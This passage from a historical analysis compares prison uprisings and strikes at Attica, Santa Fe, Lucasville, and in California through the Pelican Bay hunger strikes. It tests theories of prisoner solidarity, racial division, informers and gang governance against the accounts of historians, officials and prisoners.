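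Burton objects that this makes a revolutionary movement sound like a petition for better conditions. He describes a "Long Attica Revolt" that began in New York City's jails in 1970, spread through Auburn and continued after the shooting stopped. In his account, Black radicals led this movement and saw prison as part of a war against Black people, and the state used reform as well as violence to defeat them. Better conditions were only part of what they wanted, and perhaps not the most important part.

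Much of the evidence fits Burton's account. Herbert Blyden, one of the leading spokesmen, had taken part in a revolt at the Tombs, a city jail, the year before. Prisoners from Auburn had brought their experience to Attica, the August fast honoured a Black revolutionary, and the largest organisations in the alliance were Black. The state's leaders also saw the revolt in racial terms. When Rockefeller told President Richard Nixon about the retaking of the prison, Nixon called it "the black business".

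The revolutionaries did not speak for everyone. Wicker and Badillo recalled that when Blyden called a vote on the demand for passage to another country, most of the men showed no interest. A white prisoner testified that some men wanted to improve parole and others only wanted "more pink ice cream", and he doubted that 50 could have agreed on any point. Prisoners like him who testified had reason to distance themselves from the revolutionaries, but nearly 1,300 men, many of them there by accident, were unlikely to share one political programme.

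Black radicals probably did most of the organising, while many of the men who followed them wanted only decent treatment. L. D. Barkley, a young Black spokesman, declared, "We are men! We are not beasts". White prisoners could hear this as a claim about all prisoners, and Black prisoners could hear it both that way and as a claim about how white America had treated Black people.

### Which theories fit

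Administrative breakdown explains the start of the revolt well. Officers resented court rulings and new disciplinary rules, and felt that neither Oswald nor their own superiors would support them. Since 1970 a union contract had let senior officers choose their posts, and many chose posts away from prisoners, leaving the youngest officers to run the cellblocks. Officers also rotated so often that a group of prisoners might have a different one every day, each with his own idea of the rules. A survey found that Attica needed 40 more officers, but the state was in a financial crisis and laying people off.

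These conditions also match Goldstone and Useem's description of riots as small revolutions, with Oswald as the reformer who lacked money. But the Commission thought Attica was neither better nor worse than the state's other maximum security prisons, and that the revolt probably came there first by chance. Oswald himself had expected trouble at other prisons. If the weld on the gate had held, the revolt would have involved fewer than 300 men.

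Breakdown does not explain why the men cooperated after taking over, while prisoners in New Mexico nine years later used their freedom to attack each other. No organisation started the revolt, as Goldstone and Useem would expect, but the Muslims and the other groups greatly affected what followed. They had leaders, discipline and some practice at negotiating with each other, and the political beliefs many of them shared led them to blame the state.

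Disappointed hopes made prisoners angrier, as deprivation theory holds. Conditions had been improving slowly, and Oswald had promised more. But hardship at Attica was unequal, and the prisoners' leaders had to negotiate their alliance because a general sense of grievance was not enough to create one.

Governance theory helps explain why the rebels needed rules, passes and a police force within hours. It does less to explain why a prison of more than 2,000 men had not already developed racial gangs. Religious and political groups may be part of the answer, because they already gave their members discipline and protection. Their leaders also had less to lose from a lockdown than a gang leader who lives off the drug trade. The Muslims had sworn to give up drugs, and many prisoners no longer feared the usual punishments.

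Attica met several of the conditions that social identity theory requires. Prisoners thought the authorities' power was illegitimate, and they had learned from the metal shop strike and the Auburn revolt that they could challenge it. But the line between prisoners and staff was sharper for Black and Puerto Rican prisoners than for white ones. The guards were of a different race from Black and Puerto Rican prisoners, so racial loyalty and loyalty to other prisoners both set these men against the guards. A white prisoner shared the guards' race and had a better chance of getting a good job from them. To join the revolt, he had to side with men of other races against men of his own, and some of the rebels were never sure that he had.

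## New Mexico 1980 and Lucasville 1993

In February 1980 prisoners took over the Penitentiary of New Mexico, near Santa Fe, and killed 33 fellow prisoners in a day and a half. In April 1993 Black Muslims, a Black gang and white supremacists together held part of the prison at Lucasville, Ohio, for eleven days. Prisoners in both places hunted down suspected informers, but only those at Lucasville had leaders who could negotiate for them and keep the races from fighting.

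### The takeover at Santa Fe

The New Mexico riot began with a few drunk men in a dormitory called E-2. They had brewed alcohol from yeast and raisins, and on the night of 1 February they agreed to attack the officers who came to close the television room. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Report of the Attorney General on the February 2 and 3, 1980* (1980) describes how they overpowered four officers at about 1:40 in the morning. A gate in the main corridor, which officers were supposed to lock at night, was open. At the control centre, prisoners broke a new window with three blows of a fire extinguisher and took the keys to the whole building. Within 22 minutes, they had defeated the guards of a prison that held 1,157 men.

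Many of the men in E-2 had come from a maximum security block that officials had emptied for renovation, and the builders had left cutting torches in it. It took prisoners until after dawn to cut into Cellblock 4 with torches. The block held 96 men who needed protection from other prisoners. The men inside had watched from their windows as prisoners freed the men in the maximum security block across the yard, and had flashed SOS signals with their lights at the police beyond the fence. Officials later said they had received no reports of the signals. Officials had a key to Cellblock 4's back door, but not to the gate behind it.

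The attackers called out the names of the men they had come to kill. They killed 12 residents of Cellblock 4, torturing some first. Elsewhere, prisoners broke into the pharmacy, sniffed glue and paint thinner, and set fires. Prisoners took 12 officers hostage and beat, stabbed or raped some of them, but every officer survived. Other prisoners hid officers, dressed one in prison clothes so he could walk out, and carried the wounded into the yard.

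Relatively few men did the killing, and most of the rest wanted to get away. By 5:15 on Saturday afternoon, 356 prisoners had surrendered to the police and soldiers outside, although armed prisoners guarded some of the exits. Barely 100 remained on Sunday, when the police retook the building without resistance. The rebels at Attica had been much better at keeping men inside.

### Demands without leaders

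On Saturday afternoon the prisoners at Santa Fe handed officials a list of eleven demands, which included less crowding, better food, better recreation and schooling, an end to harassment, and a new disciplinary committee. None of the demands favoured one race, and most were similar to Attica's practical proposals.

But the men who negotiated could not speak for the others. As many as eight prisoners had two-way radios and competed to be the spokesman, often contradicting each other. On Saturday morning one of them assured the governor by telephone that nobody would get hurt, though prisoners had been killing each other for hours. Another threatened that men from Cellblock 4 would be stabbed if officials didn't cooperate. A third complained that "a couple of groups of lunatics" were running around looking for violence. According to the New Mexico Attorney General, no group was continually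 in control, and small bands of prisoners joined forces to protect themselves or to do damage.

### How far race explains the violence

Hispanic men made up 53 percent of the prison's population, white men 37 percent and Black men 9 percent. Of the 33 dead listed by the New Mexico Attorney General, 23, or about 70 percent, had Spanish surnames. Surnames are only a rough guide to ethnicity and don't show who did the killing, but so many Spanish surnames among the dead make it hard to describe the riot as a Hispanic attack on everyone else.

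A man's housing unit is a better guide to his risk than his ethnicity. Attackers killed one in eight of the men in Cellblock 4, the protection unit, and about one in fifty of those housed elsewhere. According to the Associated Press' *N.M. Prison Riot Left Legacy of Construction, Training* (1990), officials later said the killers had been settling personal grudges against informers. Others heard the man who was probably the first to die pleading in Spanish that it wasn't him and he hadn't done it. Still, 21 of the dead lived outside Cellblock 4. Some of them may also have had a reputation as informers, but in a prison full of weapons and solvents, men could also have died over a debt, an old quarrel, or something trivial.

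Black prisoners had good reason to think of the riot in racial terms. There were only about a hundred of them, and they organised to protect each other. About a dozen went to Cellblock 4 early on Saturday, where some of them rescued several people whom others were about to kill. Around noon, Black prisoners tried to leave the building as a group. On Sunday a large crowd of Hispanic prisoners chased a group of them across the yard, shouting "kill the blacks". The crowd turned back only when police and soldiers aimed their rifles at it, and officers then cut the fence to give the Black prisoners somewhere safe to stand.

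So racial hostility was real, but the attackers don't seem to have chosen most of their victims because of it. The Black prisoners' behaviour fits governance theory fairly well, since they were a small group with nobody else to protect them and relied on shared race, the one basis for loyalty they could see at a glance. Danger also united a group that was not defined by race. In Dormitory E-1, which also housed men who needed some protection, the residents blocked the door with bunks and fanned the attackers' tear gas back into the corridor. They then knocked out a window with a wrench, and 84 of them escaped.

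### What officials had done with informers

The sociologist Mark Colvin helped prepare the attorney general's report and later wrote the fullest history of the prison before the riot, *The Penitentiary in Crisis* (Colvin 1992). He wanted to explain why a prison that had been fairly calm in the early 1970s became so violent. He divides its history into periods of accommodation (1968–1974), confrontation (1975–1977) and fragmentation (1978–1980).

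In the calm years, influential prisoners helped to run education and other programmes, and staff tolerated some drug dealing. These prisoners kept the others quiet because they could lose their positions or income if there was disorder. The arrangement resembled the one Sykes had described in New Jersey. Prisoners still held a work and hunger strike in 1971, which ended after some of them destroyed property and guards used clubs and tear gas. Afterwards Felix Rodriguez, who ran the prison, rebuilt the programmes and his links with the prisoners who administered them, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *New Mexico prisoners strike for increased rights, United States, 1971*, which draws on Colvin's book. The guards responsible for security became demoralised.

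New administrators began reversing this policy in 1975. They removed prisoners from their posts in the programmes and tried to close drug smuggling routes. In June 1976 hundreds of prisoners responded with a largely orderly strike. Staff broke it by force and isolated the men they considered its leaders. Officials now had fewer rewards to offer, so they relied more on punishment, and on informers to tell them whom to punish.

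Staff played what prisoners called the "snitch game", threatening a man with disciplinary action unless he gave them information. If he talked, he might need staff protection from other prisoners. Some officers kept their informers' names secret, but others investigated so carelessly that everyone could work out who had talked. In Colvin's account, officers also punished men who refused to talk by spreading rumours that they were informers.

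Besides giving away some plans, this did greater harm by undermining the convict code, which depended on reputation. If officers can make a man falsely appear to be an informer, other prisoners can no longer rely on what they hear about him. Organising a strike becomes dangerous, because the organiser has to reveal his plan to people who may report it. A man accused of informing can ask for protection, which looks like a confession, or use violence to frighten his accusers. Colvin thinks prisoners increasingly chose violence, in small cliques whose members trusted hardly anyone else.

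The resulting divisions did not have to follow race. In New Mexico, a Hispanic prisoner might fear another Hispanic prisoner as much as a white one, and no leader of either group could promise him safety.

*Descent Into Madness*, a Prison Legal News review of a memoir by a man who lived through the riot, contrasts Attica's political awareness and cohesion with the "choked, unfocused rage" at Santa Fe, and blames half a decade of authoritarian management for the difference. That explanation agrees with Colvin's. His best evidence, though, comes from Santa Fe itself, where hundreds of prisoners had been able to strike together in 1976, less than four years before the riot. The prison's population would have changed in that time, but Colvin rejects the idea that a new type of violent prisoner was enough to explain the riot.

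It is harder to blame informers alone, because Attica had them too. But a Muslim or a Panther at Attica who worried about informers still belonged to an organisation with leaders he could trust. Informers probably do the most damage where officials have already removed the leaders and organisations that prisoners trust.

### An administration that had fallen apart

Bert Useem, who later wrote *States of Siege* with Peter Kimball, published his own explanation of the New Mexico riot in 1985. He drew on many of the same interviews with prisoners and guards but emphasised the administration's disorganisation. Programmes had collapsed and conditions had got worse since 1975, so prisoners were angrier, and staff could no longer keep basic security.

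The attorney general's report, which deliberately draws no conclusions, contains much evidence for this view. The warden was the fifth in five years. About 80 percent of the guards left in 1978, and 76 percent in 1979. On the night of the riot, one officer who had worked there for four months was responsible for 233 men in three dormitories. Written instructions were missing or out of date, so each shift captain had his own practices. Staff had asked for a test of the control centre's glass and had warned about the builders' tools. On the day the glass went in, a prisoner thanked an officer for giving the prison away. Officials were also unclear about who was in charge once the riot began. Rodriguez, by then the deputy corrections secretary, seemed to be, but the deputy warden thought the warden was.

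Colvin and Useem agree more than they disagree. Both think the prison deteriorated from 1975 and blame the people who ran it, but they differ on what did the most harm. Colvin thinks officials chose to rule by coercion, which was effective enough to destroy the prisoners' leadership, while Useem thinks officials were losing the ability to rule at all. Colvin also doubts that security lapses, crowding or bad food can explain why the prison became more disorderly, whereas Useem's explanation includes worsening conditions.

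Each account explains a different part of the riot. An open gate and weak glass explain how drunk men in one dormitory captured the whole prison, but not why they went looking for other prisoners to kill. Years of pressure to inform explain the attack on Cellblock 4 much better, but wouldn't have led to a massacre if the corridor gate had been locked. The two explanations would conflict only over a prison where stable, competent guards also ruled through informers. Colvin's argument implies that prisoners there would still be badly divided, while Useem's implies that they might never get the chance to riot.

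### Comparing riots from 1971 to 1986

In *States of Siege*, Useem and Kimball compare the Attica and New Mexico riots with those at Joliet in Illinois in 1975, at several Michigan prisons in May 1981, and at the West Virginia Penitentiary in Moundsville in 1986. They used interviews, official inquiries and court records to reconstruct each riot and the prison's recent history.

They judged solidarity without a numerical scale, from what prisoners did and how they explained it, such as whether they recognised leaders, restrained attacks on each other and on hostages, and pursued demands on behalf of everyone. Attica showed the most solidarity and New Mexico the least, and the other riots are harder to place. At Joliet, gang members angry about the transfer of gang leaders seized a cellhouse for a few hours, and a prisoner died. They acted together as a gang but didn't lead the whole prison.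 At Moundsville, prisoners killed three other prisoners, yet their spokesmen negotiated an agreement with the governor and released the hostages.

The Michigan riots show most clearly how an administration could lose control. Guards at the state's largest prison, in Jackson, defied their superiors' orders and tried to lock the prisoners in their cells. The prisoners saw that the guards had rebelled first. Within a few days, prisoners rioted there and at two other Michigan prisons. They destroyed much property, but there was no massacre like the one in New Mexico.

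Serious administrative failures preceded both the most united and the most divided riots, so they can't explain the difference. Solidarity varied with how organised prisoners already were and what beliefs they shared. New Mexico's prisoners had cliques, but nothing like Attica's political and religious groups. Where prisoners were more united, they used violence more to bargain with the state and less to settle scores, although prisoners at Attica and Moundsville still killed to settle them.

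There are two reasons to be cautious about these cases. If researchers judge solidarity partly by how few prisoners were killed, then it is circular to find that riots with more solidarity had fewer killings. Attica also happened near the height of the national prisoners' rights movement, which had faded by 1980. Its decline might have made prisoners everywhere less united, whatever officials in New Mexico did. Colvin's comparison of the Santa Fe prison before and after 1976 avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the prison to resemble Attica.

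### Eleven days at Lucasville

In 1993 most prisoners at the Southern Ohio Correctional Facility, in Lucasville, were Black, and most guards were white people from the surrounding countryside. The warden, Arthur Tate, insisted that every prisoner take a skin test for tuberculosis. Some Sunni Muslims refused because the injection contained phenol, which they regarded as a forbidden alcohol. They offered to take a different test, but Tate prepared to force them to take the skin test.

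On Easter Sunday, 11 April, before he could do so, prisoners returning from the yard attacked officers and captured L Block. Staughton Lynd, a historian and lawyer who later helped defend some of the men, argues in *Lucasville* (2004) that the Muslims had planned a limited protest to get the attention of Tate's superiors. It quickly went further, and prisoners killed nine fellow inmates, most within the first day. Several of the dead were reputed to be informers.

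Most of those killed in the first hours were white, while the Muslims who led the takeover were Black, so many prisoners expected a race war. Lynd recounts how George Skatzes, a white member of the Aryan Brotherhood, went with a Black prisoner to speak to the men gathering in separate racial groups. He told them that if the authorities stormed the block, they would shoot prisoners of any colour.

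The racial groups remained intact at Lucasville, where three organisations divided the housing units among themselves. The Muslims made their headquarters in L-6, the Aryan Brotherhood in L-2, and the Black Gangster Disciples, a gang with roots in Chicago, in L-1. Each controlled its own men, and their leaders met to agree on demands and choose negotiators. After the surrender, police found slogans on the walls such as "Black and white together", "Convict unity" and "Convict race". A state investigator described the slogans when testifying for the prosecution.

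The slogan "Convict race" expresses a shared prisoner identity in an unusual way. It keeps the idea that a man owes loyalty to his race but counts all prisoners as one race. Its appearance on a wall doesn't show how many people agreed with it, and leaders who needed their followers not to fight had a good reason to have it painted.

Officials cut off water and electricity to the block. Prisoners hung a sheet from a window with a written threat to kill a hostage, and on 14 April a state spokeswoman publicly dismissed it as the kind of threat they had been making from the start. The next day prisoners strangled an officer, Robert Vallandingham. They released two other hostages that week in return for broadcasts in which prisoners explained their grievances. The prisoners, advised by a lawyer, Niki Schwartz, then reached a 21-point agreement with officials that included a promise not to retaliate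 against any prisoner or group. On 21 April the last five hostages came out and 407 prisoners surrendered.

### Solidarity or gang violence

Ohio's prosecutors described Lucasville as a takeover by violent gangs whose leaders ordered murders. They had recordings from microphones hidden in tunnels under L Block, including one of a leaders' meeting on the morning of Vallandingham's death. They also had testimony from prisoners, notably Anthony Lavelle, who led the Black Gangster Disciples and made a deal with the state. Juries sentenced five men to death, three Black and two white. The five included Siddique Abdullah Hasan, the Muslims' prayer leader, as well as Skatzes and Jason Robb of the Aryan Brotherhood.

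Lynd describes a rebellion in which Black and white prisoners overcame racism to resist an abusive prison. He argues that prosecutors rewarded prisoners for testifying, that the recording doesn't prove the leaders made a final decision to kill an officer, and that Lavelle arranged the killing himself. Lynd was an advocate for the convicted men, and his evidence includes what they and their friends told him. The state's witnesses could expect shorter sentences or better treatment, so they also had strong reasons to shape their accounts.

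The two sides disagree much more about who was guilty than about whether the groups cooperated. The prosecution's case that Black Muslims and white supremacists jointly decided to kill Vallandingham depended on a working alliance between them. Lynd's account also requires an alliance, but he credits it with keeping the peace between prisoners and blames one faction's leader for the murder.

The prisoners demanded that officials stop making Black and white men share cells, which the prison had been doing after a court settlement about segregation. This demand makes it especially hard to say that they had stopped thinking in terms of race. They had cooperated across racial lines partly to live further apart, which fits factions protecting their own members better than men who had come to see each other as one people.

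Lucasville looks mainly like a coalition of factions, since each group kept its leaders and territory and most men took orders from their own side. The coalition formed because fighting each other would suddenly have hurt the groups more than an alliance. Fear of a lockdown no longer restrained gang leaders, because after the first afternoon one was certain whatever they did. By standing together, the groups could bargain with their hostages and protect themselves from each other, whereas fighting would have made it easier for the police to retake the block.

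The comparison with New Mexico suggests that gangs can also help prisoners act together. The attorney general found ethnic factions at Santa Fe too, but nobody controlled them, so there was no one to make an agreement with. Lucasville's factions included an openly racist one, yet their leaders could make a bargain and mostly get their men to keep it. Officials at Lucasville had also used informers. According to Lynd, Tate had opened a special post office box so that prisoners and visitors could secretly report people who broke the rules. Informing there gave prisoners reasons to kill particular men, but it had not destroyed the organisations.

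A few men may have become more loyal to each other than a coalition required. Skatzes crossed racial lines when doing so was dangerous, and he later refused to save himself by testifying against the others. In January 2011 Hasan, Robb and Keith LaMar, a Black prisoner whom a jury had also sentenced to death, went on hunger strike together. They won some of the recreation and visiting rights that Ohio's other condemned prisoners already had. But by then they had spent years in isolation under the same sentence, so their loyalty may have grown after the uprising, and it is weak evidence about the 407 men who had surrendered with them.

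## Strikes and truces across racial lines, from Folsom to Pelican Bay and after

Gang leaders at Lucasville formed their alliance during a riot, with the police outside. About twenty years later in California, men whom officials regarded as leaders of rival gangs formed a much wider alliance while in solitary confinement. California prisoners had also tried to strike together in 1968 and 1970, before gangs governed most of them, so the state has had joint protests both with and without powerful gangs.

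### San Quentin's riot and its day of unity

San Quentin had a race riot and a strike for unity within thirteen months. A newspaper history in LDF Archives' *George Jackson Clippings (Folder)* (1971) traces racial conflict there to 1912, when more than 120 Black prisoners went on hunger strike against segregation in the mess hall. By 1967 the Black Muslims were numerous enough to call a general strike, and about 1,200 Black prisoners stayed in their cells. Some white prisoners had formed a group called the Nazis. The newspaper links the hostility between these factions to a riot among 2,000 men on 21 January 1967.

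Officials said the 1,200 had stayed in because they feared reprisals from the Muslims. Officials said much the same about later strikes, but the claim is hard to test because prisoners stay in their cells whether they support a strike or fear the strikers.

The next call to strike was for prisoners of every race. *The Outlaw*, a secret prisoner newspaper, asked everyone at San Quentin to stop work on 15 February 1968 for a "Convict Unity Holiday", and demanded earlier releases and better food and living conditions. The rock band the Grateful Dead played outside the walls that day, and Dead Sources' *February 15, 1968* (2013), a page about the band, collects accounts of the strike that seem to contradict each other. One newspaper reported that the strike never happened, and another that fewer than 50 men joined. The historian Eric Cummins wrote that a fifth of the prisoners struck on the first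 day, three-quarters of the prison had shut down by the second, and the strike lasted a week.

The accounts disagree largely because they cover different days. Both newspaper reports appeared on 16 February and described only the day before, when staff had sent men to work an hour early to keep them away from the organisers. The *Berkeley Barb*, a radical weekly that had promoted the strike, reported that it then spread until most men had stopped working and the warden locked everyone up. After that, nobody could tell who was striking, so the three-quarters figure may include many men who had no choice. None of these accounts gives the strikers' race, so they are better evidence of what the organisers hoped for than of what they achieved.

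Prisoners who wanted peace had little power over those who were fighting. The San Francisco Chronicle reported another lockdown under the same warden, Louis Nelson, after five stabbings in 24 hours. An official saw a pattern of retaliation among Black, white and Mexican-American prisoners, even though inmate leaders had tried to calm them.

### The Folsom strike of 1970

In January 1970 staff at Soledad, another California prison, sent eight white and seven Black men from a maximum security wing into a new exercise yard together. According to The New York Review of Books, a fight broke out and a tower guard shot and killed three of the Black prisoners. The killings angered prisoners throughout the state, and that November the men at Folsom went on strike.

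The *Folsom Manifesto for the California Statewide Prison Strike, 1970*, reprinted by the San Francisco Bay View, says that "all races and social segments" of the prison wrote it together. It told everyone except hospital and kitchen workers to stop work at 8:30 a.m. on 3 November and not to resume until they heard from four negotiators outside the prison: Sal Candelaria of the Brown Berets, a Mexican-American organisation; Huey Newton of the Black Panthers; the lawyer Charles Garry; and a representative of a prisoners' union. "There shall be no convict committees," it added. Officials had often ended protests by transferring the leaders, but they couldn't transfer negotiators who weren't prisoners. Relying on outsiders also meant that prisoners didn't have to choose a man of one race to speak for everyone inside.

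Most of the 31 demands would have helped prisoners of any race. The strikers wanted lawyers at parole hearings, the right to join unions, and the legal minimum wage instead of the few cents an hour most earned. They also objected to indeterminate sentences, under which a board decided when to release a man and he might not know for years how long he would serve. In the manifesto, they also asked for counsellors for Black and "Brown" prisoners and an end to discrimination against them in parole, and accused officials of agitating race relations. The strikers were asking white prisoners to join a protest that openly acknowledged racism and blamed the administration for it.

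The number of white prisoners who agreed is unknown, and even the total number of strikers is doubtful. *Folsom prison strike manifesto and bill of rights 1970* (2012) gives the usual account, in which more than 2,400 men refused to leave their cells for nineteen days. But according to a photograph caption in the Sacramento Bee (1970), about 300 men refused to work, and officials then ordered a general lockup that kept 2,122 in their cells. Later writers probably counted everyone locked in a cell as a striker. Many of those men may have supported the strike, but the lockup kept them in their cells whether they did or not.

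### From the prisoners' movement to gang war

The strike ended without winning its main demands. After guards killed George Jackson in August 1971, officials isolated or moved many politically active prisoners. Within a couple of years, the Mexican Mafia and Nuestra Familia were fighting a war across several prisons. John Irwin, the sociologist who later studied Solano, had served time in California and helped found a prisoners' union. He argued that officials had let gangs take over by suppressing the organisations that might have mediated between groups.

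This resembles Mark Colvin's explanation of what happened in New Mexico and is plausible for the same reason. But California's first gangs predated the movement, and the Black Guerrilla Family came out of the movement itself, so a political organisation could also become a faction.

Prisoners also lost a grievance that had affected every race. Until 1977, the parole board controlled the release date of almost every prisoner in California. That year the state replaced most indeterminate sentences with fixed terms, which helped many prisoners but left them with one less reason to protest together.

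By the 1990s prisoners were more likely to suspect guards of starting fights between races than to strike alongside prisoners of another race. At Corcoran, guards released rivals together into small exercise yards and shot at men who fought. Prisoners called the resulting clashes "gladiator fights", though in 2000 a jury acquitted eight officers of staging them. In September 1996 more than 200 Black and Latino prisoners rioted at New Folsom, where guards shot one man dead. Prison Legal News quoted a visitor who said officials had known what would happen when they put rival gang members in the same yard.

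### Rival leaders in one corridor

Pelican Bay State Prison opened in 1989 near the Oregon border, as far as possible from the Southern California neighbourhoods where many gang members came from. Its Security Housing Unit, or SHU, had about a thousand cells. *The Short Corridor*, by the screenwriter Alessandro Camon in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, describes men spending 22 and a half hours a day in windowless cells and exercising alone in a concrete enclosure. Some had lived like this for more than twenty years.

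Most were there because investigators had "validated" them as gang members or associates, sometimes on the word of secret informers or because of a tattoo, a drawing or an interest in learning Swahili. A man could be validated without having attacked anyone. To return to an ordinary yard he had to "debrief", which meant telling officials everything he knew about his gang. Prisoners said the only other ways out of the SHU were parole and death.

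Staff had usually housed these men with others of their own racial or regional group. This prevented fights but also made it easier for gang leaders to confer and send orders to the yards. So in 2006 officials moved several presumed leaders and troublemakers into a section called the Short Corridor, where each would live beside men from rival gangs. They expected the leaders to lose touch with their followers.

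The new neighbours could not see each other, but they talked by shouting down the corridor and through the drains and air vents, and they passed books around. Most were middle-aged and had lived under the same restrictions for years, and some had taught themselves law. They discussed the Black Panthers, the Irish Republican Army and the writings of Howard Zinn and Michel Foucault. Several read a biography of Bobby Sands, who had died in the Northern Irish hunger strike of 1981.

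Dorsey Nunn, an outside organiser, stresses in The Appeal that the supposed shot-callers "had nobody to talk to but each other". The more they talked, he writes, the more they believed that the prison system benefited from their hostility. Nunn supported their campaign, but part of his explanation is hard to dispute. Rival leaders on a yard seldom talk at length, because each has to consider how his own men will react and whether the other leader might attack him. In the Short Corridor, walls kept the leaders from attacking each other, and few followers were there to object.

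Four men became the best-known representatives of what they called the Short Corridor Collective: Todd Ashker, who was white, Sitawa Jamaa, who was Black, and Arturo Castellanos and Antonio Guillen, whom officials associated with the southern and northern Hispanic groups respectively. Officials had housed three of these supposed enemies close together. Jamaa was in D1-117, Ashker in D1-119 and Castellanos in D1-121, according to the cell numbers they later printed beside their names.

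### The hunger strikes of 2011

The first strike began on 1 July 2011, after months of planning in short exchanges between cells and through relatives and lawyers. The Collective had five demands:

1. Stop punishing whole groups for one person's offence.
2. Abolish debriefing and change the rules for deciding who is active in a gang.
3. End long-term solitary confinement, as a national commission had recommended in 2006.
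4. Provide adequate food.
5. Give men in the SHU constructive programmes and small privileges, such as a weekly phone call and one photograph a year.

The first demand affected prisoners well beyond the SHU, because officials still locked down whole races after fights. These lockdowns had probably strengthened racial leaders, so men who only wanted power over their own race should have been reluctant to end them. But a leader who sold drugs could also have selfish reasons to oppose lockdowns.

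The corrections department counted about 6,600 men refusing food in 13 prisons at the height of this strike. It ended after three weeks, when officials promised to consider the demands. By September the prisoners had seen no change and struck again. This time the department said it would count a man only after he had missed nine meals in a row, and it reported about 4,250. The prisoners' supporters cited a figure of nearly 12,000 from the federal office that supervised medical care in the prisons. Camon therefore writes that participation doubled, while the department's count fell. The two totals measured different things, so a man who refused food for two days could appear in the federal total but not in the department's.

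Officials conceded pull-up bars for the exercise enclosures and a "Step Down Program". Under the program, a validated man could hope for the first time to leave the SHU without informing on anyone. He could earn his way out in four or five years by completing workbooks about his thinking, and was allowed a pack of playing cards after the second stage.

According to social identity theory, this chance of individual escape should have weakened the strikers' unity. Some prisoners entered the programme, yet the next strike was far larger. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because the programme was a slow way out, many men found it insulting, and some joined mainly to criticise it from experience.

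### The Agreement to End Hostilities

On 12 August 2012 the Collective and twelve other representatives signed a short statement, which San Francisco Bay View published with their names as *Agreement to End Hostilities* (2012). They declared that from 10 October all hostilities between racial groups would cease in the SHU, other segregation units, the ordinary yards and county jails. They said that men who quarrelled should try every diplomatic means and not let "personal, individual issues" become racial ones.

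The agreement leaves the racial groups in place. The signatories refer throughout to "our racial groups" and never ask a man to leave his group, or to eat or share a cell with someone of another race. They were trying to stop a quarrel between two men from becoming a war between thousands. Shot-callers do the same when they want to protect their business, but the signatories give a different reason. They tell prisoners to save their energy for "mutual causes", including strikes and refusals to work, and not to let officials use them against each other.

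The truce agreement also excludes some prisoners. It addresses "solid individuals" who have never agreed to debrief, and warns that investigators will plant informers from the protective yards to restart the fighting. The old convict code made much the same division between men who informed and men who didn't. So the truce united prisoners across race partly by reminding them of another group to distrust.

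Prisoners didn't all understand what they had been asked to do. Kendra Castaneda, a campaigner whose husband was in segregation at Calipatria prison, collected their letters that autumn. In *End of hostilities holds in prisons statewide and spreads to the streets*, she reports that some asked whether they also had to stop fighting within their own race. Others thought the agreement called for another hunger strike, and men at Pelican Bay, Tehachapi and Corcoran briefly refused food in October. One prisoner wrote from Pelican Bay that people there had probably misread the agreement but had used the occasion to get some local problems fixed.

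Castaneda supported the truce and could not check most of what the men told her, but she was realistic about what it required. She wrote that nobody had to hold hands or make friends with someone of another race.

### The strike of 2013 and the Ashker settlement

The third strike started on 8 July 2013. The department reported that about 30,000 prisoners refused meals at first, more than a fifth of everyone in its custody. WEDU's documentary *The Strike* uses the same total. The official count under the nine-meal rule was 12,421 men in 24 prisons on 11 July, and it fell below a thousand before the end of the month.

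About a hundred men were still refusing food in late August. By then a judge had allowed doctors to feed strikers against their will, even those who had signed requests not to be resuscitated, and officials had moved 50 strikers from Pelican Bay to other prisons. Officials let the four representatives meet in the law library to decide what to do. State legislators had promised hearings, and the men called off the strike after 59 days.

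They had not won their main demands, but a lawsuit was already under way. Ashker and another signatory, Danny Troxell, had begun it in 2009, and lawyers later expanded it to cover about 500 men who had each spent more than ten years in the SHU. California settled *Ashker v. Governor* on 1 September 2015, before trial. Officials would no longer send a man to the SHU merely for belonging to a gang. They would send him there only for a serious offence committed in prison, and for a fixed term. Almost all the men who had been in solitary for more than ten years would move to ordinary yards.

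In a statement published by the Center for Constitutional Rights, the plaintiffs called the Agreement to End Hostilities the foundation of their movement. They had good reason to, since it had made the largest strike possible. But the state also faced a trial in which it would have to defend keeping men in windowless cells for decades, a practice that a United Nations expert had called torture. Even without a strike, the lawsuit might have led to a similar settlement, perhaps with less public attention.

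### How gangs made a large strike possible

An organiser without a gang would have had to persuade thousands of men of several races, most of whom he couldn't meet, that enough others would join. At San Quentin in 1968, organisers could only print an appeal in *The Outlaw* and wait for prisoners to respond. Truthout describes the Collective as a political alliance of twenty "main representatives" of the racial groups. The Collective needed an agreement between a few representatives, who could pass it down through groups that already existed.

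Two of the letters in Castaneda's report show the same structure from the viewpoint of prisoners outside the leadership. Heshima Denham wrote from Corcoran that his unit was in full "adherence/compliance" with the agreement and asked whether the main representatives could clarify one point. A man at Tehachapi said there was little to do but wait for "the fellas up north" to decide on the next step. Both men were hundreds of miles from Pelican Bay and expected to receive directions.

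A hunger strike was also an easy form of protest for rival groups to agree on. Each man could do it in his own cell, so he didn't have to trust men of another race with his safety, as the men at Attica did. If one group gave up early, it didn't expose the others to attack. But the man at Tehachapi thought officials could let the strikers starve. He proposed that everyone refuse to share a cell instead, because that would take away beds the prisons couldn't spare.

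The threat of a lockdown, which should restrain gang leaders according to governance theory, meant little to men who had already spent decades locked down. Officials had almost nothing left to take from them, and they all badly wanted a way out of the SHU. The strike was therefore mainly a coalition of factions. Years of conversation may have given the men in the Short Corridor something closer to a common prisoner identity, but their followers on the yards had not taken part in those conversations.

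### Whether gangs ordered the strike to regain power

Jeffrey Beard, who ran the corrections department in 2013, said publicly that the hunger strike was an attempt by gangs to recover their power over other prisoners and that many strikers were acting under pressure. He argued that more people would suffer if the leaders returned to the yards.

He had some evidence. Officials had validated the four spokesmen as members of the four historic gangs, one from each. Camon admired the strikers but accepted that nothing so large could happen without the gangs' consent. He also mentions a federal indictment accusing a Mexican Mafia member of directing a coalition of Los Angeles gangs from his cell, which suggests isolation had not ended such men's influence. Few prisoners would have felt entirely free to ignore their requests.

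The strikers replied that officials had done more than anyone to keep the races fighting. Jamaa (2013), in *CDCR's $9.2 billion corruption machine vs. Prison Human Rights Movement*, wrote midway through the strike that the department had encouraged self-destructive behaviour and heightened racial hostility. Ashker denied ever belonging to the Aryan Brotherhood. Camon adds that a truce between the races threatens the gangs' justification, because men join them for protection against other races.

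That last argument is weaker than it looks, because shot-callers also discipline their own members, collect debts and run the drug trade, all of which are easier when they are at peace with rivals. Their ability to stop a war by signing an agreement also shows that they still have power.

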